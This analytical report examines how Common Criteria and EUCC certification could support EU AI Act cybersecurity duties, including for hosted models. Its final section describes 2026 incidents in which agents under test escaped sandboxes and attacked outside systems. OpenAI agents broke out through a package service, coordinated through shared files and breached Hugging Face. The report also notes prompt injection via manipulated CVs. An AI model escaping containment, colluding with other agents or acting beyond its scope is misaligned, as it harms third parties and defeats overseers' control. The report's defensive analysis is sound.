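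Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (text as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). This duty covers roughly what the earlier examples were meant to certify: the weights, the servers and the room that houses them.

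Yet Article 42 creates no presumption of conformity with Article 55. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers may rely on codes of practice until a harmonised standard exists. Meeting such a standard would bring a presumption of conformity, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) confirms that following the codes does not. Certification therefore brings a legal benefit for protecting the model against attacks, where the Common Criteria have most difficulty, but no comparable benefit for protecting the machines around it, where they work better.

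A provider could still offer a certificate as evidence under Article 55, but it would have to add evidence about its buildings and staff. This is because a Security Target can assume that only trustworthy people have physical access to a server, while Article 55 makes the provider responsible for protecting that server. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a second Cybersecurity Act, which, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), would extend certification to an organisation's overall "cyber posture". A scheme of that kind could cover the provider's staff and physical security.

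The Digital Omnibus postpones the high-risk duties to fixed dates. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to apply. The Commission had wanted to link the delay to the readiness of supporting standards, but the duties will now begin even if the standards are late.

| Provision | Whom it concerns | Effect | Applies from |
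|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15(5) | High-risk AI systems | Duty to resist attacks, including the named kinds | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| Article 42(2) | High-risk systems with a certificate under an EU scheme | Presumption for whatever the certificate covers | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 42(3), new | High-risk systems that also meet the Cyber Resilience Act | Counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements | 2 August 2026 |
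| Article 55(1)(d) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duty to protect the model and its physical infrastructure | 2 August 2025 |

The Omnibus postponed only the sections that contain the high-risk duties, so the presumption of conformity in Article 42 has been available since August 2026, sixteen months before the first of those duties applies. An evaluation can take longer than that, so a vendor who wants a certificate doesn't have much time.

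### EUCC certificates

EUCC was the first certification scheme that the Commission adopted under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, and it uses the Common Criteria as its method. It has two assurance levels, which depend on the vulnerability analysis:

| EUCC level | Vulnerability analysis | A working attack sinks the product if it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2 | Less than 10 |
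| High | AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5 | Less than 14, 20 or 25 respectively |

The last column follows from the attack-potential table in the evaluation method. By the earlier estimates, a new jailbreak or a technician's theft of weights would make a product fail evaluation even at the lower level if its Security Target claimed resistance to that attack.

*Our First EUCC Certificate* describes the first certificate issued by the certification body of atsec, a security company. It covers Blancco File Eraser 8.7.1, a program for deleting files, at the "substantial" level, with the EAL2 package, AVA_VAN.2 and a requirement on flaw repair. One of atsec's own laboratories evaluated the product. Under EUCC, accredited private bodies can issue certificates at this level, so the evaluator and the certifier may belong to the same company. The Swedish accreditation body and the national certification authority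 oversee atsec's work, but this differs from having a government scheme review each evaluation. Economists who worry about lenient laboratories would want to know how well atsec separates its laboratory from its certification body.

According to Chambers, ANSSI had already issued France's first certificates under the scheme in 2025, so this one was not the scheme's first. It is unclear whether any AI system holds one. Neither atsec's announcement nor the Rome programme mentions such a system, but neither was meant as a list of certificates. To find out, someone would have to go through the certificates that the EU's cybersecurity agency publishes and read the boundary in each Security Target.

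It is also unclear whether Article 42 requires the scheme or each certificate to be referenced in the EU's Official Journal, because its phrase "the references of which" could apply to either. If it means the scheme, EUCC's publication there in 2024 as a Commission regulation may be enough. Otherwise, somebody has to publish a reference to each certificate.

### The draft standard behind Article 15

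A vendor can also earn a presumption by following a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission has requested and cited in the Official Journal. For the cybersecurity part of Article 15, the candidate is CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), drafted by two of the three European standards bodies. (ETSI is the third.)

The draft was released for comment in May 2026, and DIN (2026), the German standards institute, accepted comments until 15 July. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027, which would leave vendors less than eleven months before the first high-risk duties begin. CLR Labs' abstract describes the standard as harmonised, but it won't be harmonised until the Commission cites it.

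The draft's structure follows the law closely. The provider first describes the system's circumstances and assets, then identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and finally chooses measures. For each of the five problems named in Article 15, the draft has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. "Control" means limiting the consequences, as the refund quota did in the earlier example. A binding annex covers AI-specific assets. Judging by the terms the draft defines, these probably include training data, weights and system prompts.

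The draft also defines indirect prompt injection as an attack that hides instructions in data an AI system later processes. This definition covers the doctored invoice and the applicant's CV, so a vendor no longer has to define the threat itself, as it would have when working from ETSI's 2023 tables. But the clause on generative AI is at most a page long.

The draft's testing chapter creates a difficulty for CLR Labs because it has clauses on red-team testing, and on poisoning resistance and adversarial testing, which both involve attacking the model. A product that passed only ordinary penetration tests of its AI-specific assets might therefore lack some of the evidence the draft calls for, even though the profile takes its assets from that draft. CLR Labs may have modules that fill this gap.

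The drafters promise objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but these probably don't resemble the error rates for fingerprint sensors, since the clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page. The draft also lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies them in its documentation. That is sensible for a young field, but two providers could satisfy the same standard with very different levels of protection.

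CEN-CENELEC leaves conventional cybersecurity of the supporting infrastructure outside the scope, while noting that AI systems depend on it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a finished European standard, covers some of that material. One of its thirteen principles is to secure the infrastructure. ETSI also has a companion document on assessing conformity with the standard.

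### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software products sold in the EU. It would apply to the illustrative inference server, but generally not to a model that customers reach only through a website. A certificate under an EU scheme creates a presumption of conformity here too (text of the law reproduced in Springlex, 2024).

Under the new third paragraph of Article 42 of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that act "shall be deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* (2026) confirms that this rule has applied since 2 August 2026.

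A vendor might try to use this to get around the "in so far as" limit, which the new paragraph doesn't repeat. It would obtain an EUCC certificate for the ordinary parts of its product, use the certificate to show conformity with the Cyber Resilience Act, and then claim that the product complies with Article 15.

The plan shouldn't work, because the product counts as compliant only in so far as its declaration of conformity covers the requirements of Article 15. The Omnibus explains that its change was only meant to make this existing rule more visible. But the manufacturer writes the declaration, and a careless or optimistic manufacturer could claim more than the evidence supports until an authority checks it.

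Laboratories and vendors seem more interested in the Cyber Resilience Act than in the AI Act. In ICCC's Rome programme, six talk titles link EUCC with the Cyber Resilience Act. Only CLR Labs' title mentions the AI Act.

### A certified system with an uncertified model

Suppose the vendor of the recruitment system follows Nielson's strategy and obtains an EUCC certificate with the model outside the security functionality. The server accepts only signed weights and logs every administrative action, and a mediator limits the model to writing a score from 0 to 100 beside each application. The applicant with the white type scores 98. The mediator accepts the score because it is within the permitted range, and the employer invites him to an interview instead of somebody better qualified.

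The best argument that the vendor could rely on the certificate to show that it met Article 15 begins with the flexibility of the duty. Article 15 applies to the whole system, and its measures have to suit the risks and circumstances. The named attacks call for measures only "where appropriate", and those measures include controlling an attack as well as preventing it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has also argued that AI is essentially software, so software security measures can carry over, though it says this approach has limits.

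This argument is convincing for some products. A lift, for example, might use a camera and a model to keep its doors open when somebody is in the way. A vandal could put up a printed pattern that stops the model from recognising people. If a rule-based controller limits the force of the doors, they bump a passenger gently and open again. A certificate for the controller would be good evidence that the system controls the effects of an adversarial example, even though the evaluators never examined the model.

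The argument fails for the recruitment system, because the harm is the score itself. The law requires resilience against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's outputs, and the applicant altered his score. He was "unauthorised" even though the employer invited him to apply, because the invitation authorised him only to submit a CV. The vendor might dispute this, but adversarial examples often arrive through a channel that the attacker is allowed to use.

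A broader objection to relying on such a certificate is that it would mostly cover the conventional security of the server, the log and the mediator. The legislators explain in the Omnibus that the requirements for high-risk systems address risks specific to AI and complement other product laws without duplicating them. CEN-CENELEC drew the scope of prEN 18282 in the same way, and the draft leaves conventional security to other standards.

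It would still cover something under most of the headings in Article 15:

| Problem named in Article 15 | What a certificate without the model could cover | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Who can change the stored training data | Doctored examples from sources the vendor chose to use |
| Model poisoning | Rejection of weights without the developer's signature | A model that somebody poisoned before the developer signed it |
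| Adversarial examples | Limits on what the system does after a mistake | The mistaken output |
| Confidentiality attacks | Theft of weights from the disk, leaks between tenants | What the model's replies give away |
| Model flaws | Isolation of the model from other systems | The flaw |

The words "or parts thereof" in Article 42 seem to allow this kind of partial credit. The recruitment vendor could therefore use its certificate for the signature check and the protection of stored data, but would need separate evidence that the model resists manipulated CVs. Claiming a presumption for all of Article 15 would contradict the plain meaning of "in so far as".

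Putting the model inside the boundary wouldn't by itself solve the vendor's problem. If the Security Target requires only that nobody can steal the model's weights, the certificate helps the vendor no more with adversarial examples than before. The vendor would get that part of the presumption only if the Security Target also included a requirement about manipulated inputs, perhaps with an error rate for each type of attack in a catalogue. An authority would still have to decide whether that rate was "appropriate".

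The vendor will usually be the first to judge how much of Article 15 its certificate covers. Among the uses listed in Annex III, an outside body can currently be involved in the assessment only for biometric systems, as the European Parliament and Council note, so a recruitment vendor assesses its own compliance. But the Security Target is public, and a market surveillance authority or a rejected applicant's lawyer can see in it where the vendor drew the boundary.

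## A hosted model that changes after certification

The recruitment vendor could name the version of its system that the laboratory had examined. A company that serves its own model through its own cloud may find this harder, because it can change the service every week without its customers installing anything. The owner of a certified router can choose between a new security patch and the certified version, but customers of a hosted model get whatever the maker is running that day. As Patel points out, they cannot set up the evaluated configuration themselves, because the maker operates the only deployment.

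### Two ordinary weeks

Suppose the maker has certified its service. The boundary contains the gateway, the inference engine, the accelerator drivers, a mediator for tool requests and a learned output filter. The accelerators themselves are in the environment, and the Security Target specifies their type. The Security Target classifies both the weights and the system prompt (the standing instructions that the maker puts before every conversation) as signed data.

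CCUF's *What happens when a certified product changes?* gives an example in which even an update from v1.0 to v1.0.1 takes a product outside its certificate. The last column is the author's estimate of how a national scheme would class each change to the hosted model.

| What changes | Does the service leave the evaluated configuration? | Probable class |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, unless the filter reads the model's internal calculations | None, or major |
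| Quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory) | Not if only the file changes; yes if the engine needs new code | None, or as for the engine |
| System prompt | No, unless the manuals prescribe its wording | None |
| Filter | Yes | Major, because somebody has to measure its error rates again |
| Inference engine | Yes | Minor or major |
| Drivers | Yes | Minor if the design and interfaces stay the same |
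| Accelerator type | Yes | Minor if the interface stays the same, otherwise major |

If a maker keeps the model out of the security functionality, new weights can change every reply customers receive without affecting the certificate, but after a driver update that nobody notices, the certificate no longer covers the service. A maker can't keep the model out if it uses a filter like Anthropic's latest one.

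### Minor and major changes

The members of the recognition arrangement use a procedure called assurance continuity for changed products. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the committee responsible for the arrangement's technical rules, sets out three routes. Under maintenance, the developer analyses the impact of a change and the national scheme adds the new version to the existing certificate. Under re-evaluation, a laboratory examines the changed product, reusing earlier results where they still apply, and the scheme issues a new certificate. Re-assessment is for an unchanged product when attacks on it have improved.

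A change is minor, and qualifies for maintenance, if it affects the assurance so little that no evaluator needs to repeat any work on the product. Otherwise it is major and requires re-evaluation. The classification depends on the effect on the assurance, not the amount of code changed. For example, if the maker changed only the score above which the filter blocks a reply, both error rates in the Security Target would shift. CCDB doesn't class bug fixes in advance, because nobody can predict how far their effects reach.

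The rules are more lenient for products that evaluators examined less closely. At EAL1, a change to the source code can count as minor because the evaluators never received it. A developer that expects to change its service often therefore has a reason to choose a low assurance level.

The older rules normally allowed maintenance for two years after certification. The current rules, translated into Japanese in CCDB's *保証継続* (2024) and adopted for the Swedish scheme in CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025), allow it until the certificate expires. A maker that changes something every week would have to write 260 impact analyses over a five-year certificate. It would also have to consider the changes together, because the rules class a set of minor changes as major if their combined effect is major. IPA, which runs the Japanese scheme, asks developers to compare each new version with both the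 previous version and the one originally certified. Under the current rules, any change that may affect the confidentiality or integrity of the development environment is also major. Moving the filter's training to a rented data centre might therefore be a major change, even if the resulting filter were the same.

Maintenance gives no assurance about attacks discovered since certification. That requires a re-assessment, which would suit the gateway whose attack score fell from 13 to 4 after an AI tool made the attack easier. The laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis at the level originally claimed. If the product passes and the certificate holder publishes the report, the scheme extends the certificate. If it fails, the holder can publish the lower level the product reached and keep the certificate, or keep the report private and have the certificate archived. But under these rules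 the holder requests the re-assessment, so a holder who expects a poor result can choose not to ask for one. The laboratory also works from the original Security Target, so it can consider new ways of carrying out a listed threat but can't add threats that the document omits.

### How far behind a certificate runs

Certificates follow releases slowly even for a conventional product such as Oracle's database. CSEC's *Common Criteria Certificate* for Oracle AI Database 26ai covers version 23.26.0 with the October 2025 patch update, on one operating system. Its identification number contains the year 2024, so if the scheme numbers evaluations when they start, this one took at least nine months. Oracle's *Common Criteria certifications* still lists a "Database 23ai" as in evaluation against the same profile, so Oracle probably renamed the product during the evaluation. The two previous certified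 releases on that list date from December 2018 and June 2021.

A company selling access to a frontier model could hardly wait that long. If it released a new model every two months and a new build of its engine every week, a nine-month evaluation would end with four newer models and about 39 newer builds. (These intervals are illustrative.)

Speeding up the laboratories would help less than one might hope. Even an evaluation that took only a month would finish four builds behind.

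### Evaluating the patch process

ISO's draft *1st DTS 9569 Patch Management* (2022), from the working group in charge of the standard, admits in its introduction that the Common Criteria contain no method for evaluating only what a patch has changed. It adds that developers often supply patched versions of certified products but have mostly avoided the effort of certifying them again.

ISO (2023) published the finished specification, ISO/IEC TS 9569, that November. Under this approach, the laboratory also examines during the first evaluation how the developer will handle later patches. The draft defines a new assurance requirement for this, ALC_PAM, with 25 work units. Its examples of what the developer should have in place include monitoring for flaws, a report on whether each flaw is relevant to security, rules for releasing patches, and a self-assessment of whether the company follows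 its own rules. An example set of functional requirements covers how the product downloads and activates a patch.

The specification doesn't cover tests of the patched product. It describes options that schemes might adopt for patched versions, but leaves the implementation to each scheme. A customer therefore can't assume that a product with ALC_PAM keeps its certificate after an update.

The German agency, the BSI, has the longest record with the method. In June 2021, two years before the method was published, it certified the firewall genugate 10.0 at EAL4+ and accepted ALC_PAM as part of the certificate for the first time, according to Bundesdruckerei's *Unique Worldwide* (2021), a press release for the firewall's maker. In Rome on 1 October 2026, a certifier from the BSI and the head of the laboratory secuvera spoke about their first practical experience with the method. Their abstract,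 ICCC's *Using the ISO 9569 Patch Management Methodology in Practice* (2026), raises but doesn't answer the questions of whether the method fits real situations and whether it has had unexpected consequences. The BSI still speaks of initial experience five years after genugate, which suggests that few vendors have used the method.

### What a certificate could cover instead of a version

Patel asks what the unit of certification should be when the product is a series of builds. He mentions certifying a smaller, more stable core, or certifying the process that produces the builds and checking some of them. He says neither approach is ready for schemes to use yet.

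Certifying only the core is the easiest option to try, because it needs the fewest new rules. The maker of the hosted model could certify just the gateway, the mediator and the check on the weights' signature. The four refund rules in this core don't change every week. If the engine ran on separate machines and its interface to the core stayed the same, the maker could treat an engine update as a minor change outside the certified boundary. However, tenant separation depends on the engine, so it would be assumed rather than evaluated.

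Certifying the process would bring the engine and the filter back in. The laboratory would check that no build goes into service until it has passed specified tests, and TS 9569 provides part of the framework. For a learned filter, one of these could be the earlier test with 3,000 plainly harmful requests, which a filter that misses 0.1% passes only 5% of the time. But a maker that retrains and tests again until something passes will get such a filter through sooner or later. With twenty independent attempts at that miss rate, the chance that at least one passes is

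1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The process would therefore have to count failed attempts and use fresh requests each time. Someone other than the maker should hold the requests, or the maker may end up training the next filter on them.

Suppose a laboratory samples four of a year's 52 weekly builds at random. If one build is faulty, the chance of picking it is 4/52, or about 8%. If a fault persists for 13 builds, the chance of picking at least one of them rises to about 70%, though the evaluators still have to notice the fault. Sampling therefore works reasonably well only for lasting faults, and it finds them after customers have used the build. That delay may be tolerable for refunds with a daily quota, but not for a fault that lets somebody copy the weights, which can be done within a week.

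These approaches can be combined, and a sensible maker would probably start with a certified core and add an examined process for the filter. Patel cites a 2025 preprint by Lopez-Flores and Muñoz, *Evidence-Centric Certification Maintenance for Learning-Enabled Systems Under Continuous Change*, as the nearest current work. He describes it as machinery for keeping certification evidence up to date as a system with learned parts changes. The rules on assurance continuity already require developers to do something like this by hand, listing the evidence each change affects for each assurance requirement. Automating that work would make 260 impact analyses more manageable, but it wouldn't settle what the maker should claim about the filter, which Patel regards as the half of the problem that is still open.

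### From a database to a database service

Oracle has the nearest worked precedent for certifying a service. At the Rome conference on 29 September 2026, its engineer Brandon Harvey presented a module, still in preparation, that would extend the Protection Profile for databases to those a provider runs for its customers. According to the abstract, ICCC's *From DBMS to DBaaS* (2026), the talk would explain where the boundary lies, how duties are divided between the provider and the underlying cloud platform, and which threats arise only in a service. The module's reusable requirements cover tenant isolation, customer-controlled keys, and the integrity of audit records. The users' forum also put databases and the cloud on the agenda of its autumn workshop, CCUF (2026).

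Most of this would also apply to a hosted model. The clinic and the accounting firm both need isolation and records that the provider's administrators can't alter undetected. Splitting duties between provider and platform would help wherever a model's maker rents its accelerators from someone else.

Customer-controlled keys work less well for a hosted model. The clinic could hold the key to its stored conversations and withdraw it when leaving the service, but the engine needs each prompt unencrypted to answer it. The weights belong to the maker, so no customer's key protects them.

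A more basic difference between databases and hosted models is what an update may change. A query on the same data should give the same result after a database upgrade, and an evaluator can run it on both versions and compare. Makers release new models because they want different replies. A module for hosted models could require that an update leave the isolation and the records intact, but evaluators could not check the replies by comparing them with the old model's.

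### What hosted services pass today

Cloud providers mostly rely on a different kind of scheme, which checks an organisation against a catalogue of controls, meaning measures such as encrypting stored data, reviewing accounts or screening staff. The main American example is FedRAMP, which uses NIST's catalogue to authorise cloud services for federal agencies. In its traditional procedure, the provider documents how it implements each control. An independent assessor reads the documents, interviews staff, scans the systems and runs a penetration test. After authorisation, the provider reports monthly on its scans and unfixed weaknesses, and the assessor returns every year.

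In March 2026, DBTA's *5 Minute Briefing Oracle* (2026) reported new approvals for Oracle's government clouds at FedRAMP High and at IL5, a level set by the Defense Department. The approvals added services to an existing list. Such an authorisation covers an operation that is expected to grow and change, so it suits a hosted model much better than a certificate for version 23.26.0 does.

The monthly reports address the drift that Patel describes, because someone has to keep checking the system after the first day. The assessor also examines things that a Security Target can cover with assumptions, such as who can enter the server room and how the company screens those people.

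FedRAMP lacks a statement of the threats to this particular product and an argument that its functions counter them. The catalogue is much the same for a payroll service and a language model, so an assessor can check off encryption, access control and logging without anyone asking what a doctored invoice could do. The penetration test covers prescribed routes, including attacks by one tenant on another, but produces no score like the evaluation method's attack potential. Buyers also can't directly compare the "High" labels in FedRAMP and EUCC, because FedRAMP's refers to the damage a breach would cause, while EUCC's depends on the strength of the attacks that evaluators considered.

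NIST is trying to make its catalogue fit AI better. In August 2025 it proposed "control overlays", which select and adapt existing controls for particular uses, such as a company running a generative model or an AI agent. An overlay could add some of the missing threats to an assessment like FedRAMP's. NIST is also writing a Cyber AI Profile, a guide for organisations that builds on its general cybersecurity framework. After a workshop on the preliminary draft in January 2026, it began strengthening the technical material on agents and other subjects, according to NTIA's *NIST NCCoE Cyber AI Profile Virtual Working Session Series*. Neither document provides for a graded test of resistance to attack.

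Europe has been slower. ENISA published a draft certification scheme for cloud services in December 2020, but governments disagreed about whether the highest level should exclude providers subject to foreign law. The Commission had not adopted the scheme when it proposed the second Cybersecurity Act in January 2026. Without the scheme, the maker of a hosted high-risk system who wants the AI Act's presumption of conformity has to use EUCC, which certifies fixed versions, for a service that changes every week.

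## The containment failures of 2026 read against a certificate's assumptions

Before releasing a hosted model, its maker tests how much damage the model could do, usually with some safeguards switched off to measure its full ability. The test environment then has to keep the model away from other people's computers. In 2026 several of these environments failed, and models under test broke into outside companies' systems.

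No source reports that any of these environments held a Common Criteria certificate, so this section compares the failures with a hypothetical Security Target. The assumptions below are the author's guesses at what a vendor would have written.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the intended protection was to run each agent in its own isolated container with no direct internet connection. The agents fetched software packages from a third-party service that OpenAI hosted internally and that could itself reach the internet.

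From 8 July, agents used previously unknown flaws in the package service to get online. They were looking for the answers to their tasks and guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents collaborated and about 700 of them took part in the attack (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July.

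A Security Target would probably have covered the containers and the network controls, and left the package service in the operational environment with an assumption such as "the package service gives agents only approved software." That assumption would have been false, because the service also gave agents a way out of containment and a place to leave messages for one another.

OpenAI had "tested and validated" the sandbox beforehand, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But by 26 May agents had reached the internet through the package service, and an internal team noticed some of this at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that it didn't have to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service. It closed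 the routes it knew about and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. A certificate issued in April could have remained valid throughout, because a re-assessment begins only when the holder asks for one.

### A simulation connected to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January 2026, and describes a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found nothing else as serious.

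All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, Irregular. The model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. It was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's production data. In another it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

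Irregular's environment failed for other developers too. OpenAI (2026) says that one of its models attacked a real website because the site shared its name with the fictional target. Irregular also told OpenAI of related incidents with models from other labs, which OpenAI doesn't identify. A search found no account of such an incident from Meta or Google.

The Security Target would have assumed that *the host has no route to the internet*. This assumption was already false when the exercises began. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the connection, and neither knew it was open.

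In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools during an evaluation that began on 25 July. It told them which simulated networks to attack, but not what they could do with the connection. OpenAI reports 19 events outside the permitted scope. Two involved its GPT-5.6 Sol, which, for example, registered accounts with outside services. The others involved another lab's models, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

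Here the Security Target might have assumed that *agents use the internet only to obtain tools*, but nobody had enforced that rule or even told the agents about it.

### What an evaluation would have caught

| Kind of failure | Example | Step most likely to catch it | Why it might still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in an enforcing component | OpenAI's package service | Review of the security architecture (ADV_ARC), then vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | Evaluators may find the route out but not the flaw |
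| Deployment outside the evaluated configuration | Irregular's open connection | Installation from the manual (AGD_PRE) and independent testing (ATE_IND) | The laboratory tests its own installation, not the customer's |
| Threat that nobody listed | Messages between OpenAI's agents, internet use at the UK institute | Evaluation of the Security Target (ASE) | Evaluators don't have to show that the list of threats is complete |

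If the vendor had assigned the package service to the environment, the laboratory wouldn't have tested it. But a vendor who claims that no agent can reach the internet would struggle to defend that boundary. The service has its own internet connection, and isolation would fail if it behaved as badly as it could, so the vendor can't leave it out of the evaluation as it could a model behind a mediator. Evaluators who listed every channel out of the containers would have found the service early, and could have questioned the isolation claim without knowing of any flaw.

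Vulnerability analysis is a less reliable safeguard, because the agents found several flaws that nobody had published. As with ROCA, evaluators could have examined the right component and still missed the problem. On 19 July agents also used an operating-system flaw that was already public. An evaluator's search for known flaws could have found it, but it was recent and may have appeared only after an evaluation ended.

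The open connection would have been the easiest of the failures to detect. An evaluator could have spent a minute trying to load an outside website from inside the environment. The laboratory would run this test only if isolation were a requirement rather than an assumption, and it would use a machine set up according to the manual. If that machine passed and Irregular then misconfigured another, the certificate would still be accurate.

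The Common Criteria requirement for testing of external entities (FPT_TEE) could close this gap. The vendor could use it to promise that the environment tries to reach the internet before each run and blocks the run if the attempt succeeds. The evaluator would connect a cable and see whether the run starts. The check before each run would probably have stopped the incidents at Irregular if it had covered every route. Anthropic lists validating all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented them.

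OpenAI intended most agents to work separately, but it doesn't list communication between them among the risks its network controls addressed. The risks it lists are uncontrolled outbound traffic, prohibited destinations and poor visibility of who did what. The agents didn't need to exploit a flaw to send the first messages, because they shared a login to the package service and could leave files there. An evaluator could have tested for this by writing a file from one container and reading it from another, but would have had no reason to do so unless the Security Target listed the threat. An experienced evaluator might have raised the threat anyway, but the method doesn't require that.

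### The model as a threat agent

The standard defines a user as a person or outside system that interacts with the product. A subject is an active part of the product, such as a process, that performs operations, often on a user's behalf. A user can also be a threat agent, like the dishonest administrator of the inference server.

In a test environment, the researcher who starts the run is the user, and the process that carries out the model's commands is the subject. Access rules usually give a subject its user's permissions because they assume the subject does what the user wants. No researcher asked for the July attack on Hugging Face. A log that traced the attack to the researcher who started the run would have been correct, but it wouldn't have shown who chose the target.

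If the vendor lists the model as a threat agent, the boundary must expand to include every service the model can reach, unless the requirements would hold even with that service under the model's control. That brings in the package service, the software that separates the containers from their host, and the monitoring. The vendor can't assume that the model will follow its instructions or treat their description of its environment as true. Each run also needs its own identity, because a service can't distinguish between agents that share a login or block only one of them.

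Some of the evidence suggests "threat agent" is too harsh a term. Several of OpenAI's agents read the messages and refused to join. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and its most recent model stopped when it realised its target was real, although Claude Opus 4.7 realised the same and carried on. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in production could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

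But the standard's term also covers accidents, so it doesn't imply malice. The hundredfold reduction is less reassuring with so many agents. If it had applied evenly to the 700 that attacked Hugging Face, it would have left seven, and each could have shared what it found with the others.

Testing against such a threat agent requires an estimate of its attack potential. The author used the general table to estimate this for the route that agents found in July. The agents were online a day after the evaluations resumed, so elapsed time adds 0 or 1 point. Finding an unknown flaw takes an expert, which adds 6. The package service was a commercial product, the agents had constant access to it, and they used ordinary tools, so the other factors add nothing. With a total of 6 or 7, the environment fails at every level of vulnerability analysis. If evaluators counted hundreds of agents as specialised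 equipment, the total would be 10 or 11 and the environment would pass levels 1 and 2. Evaluators could also argue for more elapsed time, because the main model had trained while earlier routes were open.

The environment also gave the agents much of their motivation, which the score does not count. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Removing impossible tasks might have made an attack much less likely without changing the score.

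A more basic difficulty is that a Security Target has to specify which attackers the product resists, but here the attacker is the model under test, and the purpose of the test is to find out how strong it is. Anthropic writes that safety testing comes before a model's release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". A vendor could start from the strongest model already tested, add a margin, and state that the certificate doesn't apply to anything stronger. Somebody would then have to judge a new model's strength before putting it in the environment.

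The laboratory would face a similar problem. A simple test program can check a mediator's fixed rules, but it won't find unknown flaws in a package service. To find those, evaluators would want a capable model, and they would need a secure place to run it.

### What the developers changed

OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment and began moving high-risk code into virtual machines with two independent layers of network control. The new design allows for any single service or machine already being compromised, so in Security Target terms, OpenAI no longer assumes that supporting services are sound. In August, OpenAI was still holding a significant number of workloads until they met the new requirements.

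It also extended its monitoring, in which other models examine the agents' reasoning and actions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July incident through the new system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This test was lenient because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with that incident in mind. The system faced a real incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet through another misconfiguration. It flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Since these monitors are learned components, a laboratory would need some measure of what they miss.

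Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and promised to check its vendors more rigorously. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return. Anthropic has also added a deliberately misconfigured exercise that has no legitimate solution to its pre-release tests.

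Outside reviewers gained more freedom during the autumn. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face incident, a period that excluded the warnings in May and June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced access for six METR employees, who may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

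In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. A Common Criteria laboratory would rarely get that much access. But the assessors don't work to a published set of requirements under a national authority, and the tasks ITPro describes cover how the models behave and how that behaviour is monitored, not whether the sandbox contains them. None of these announcements commits either company to certifying its test environments.

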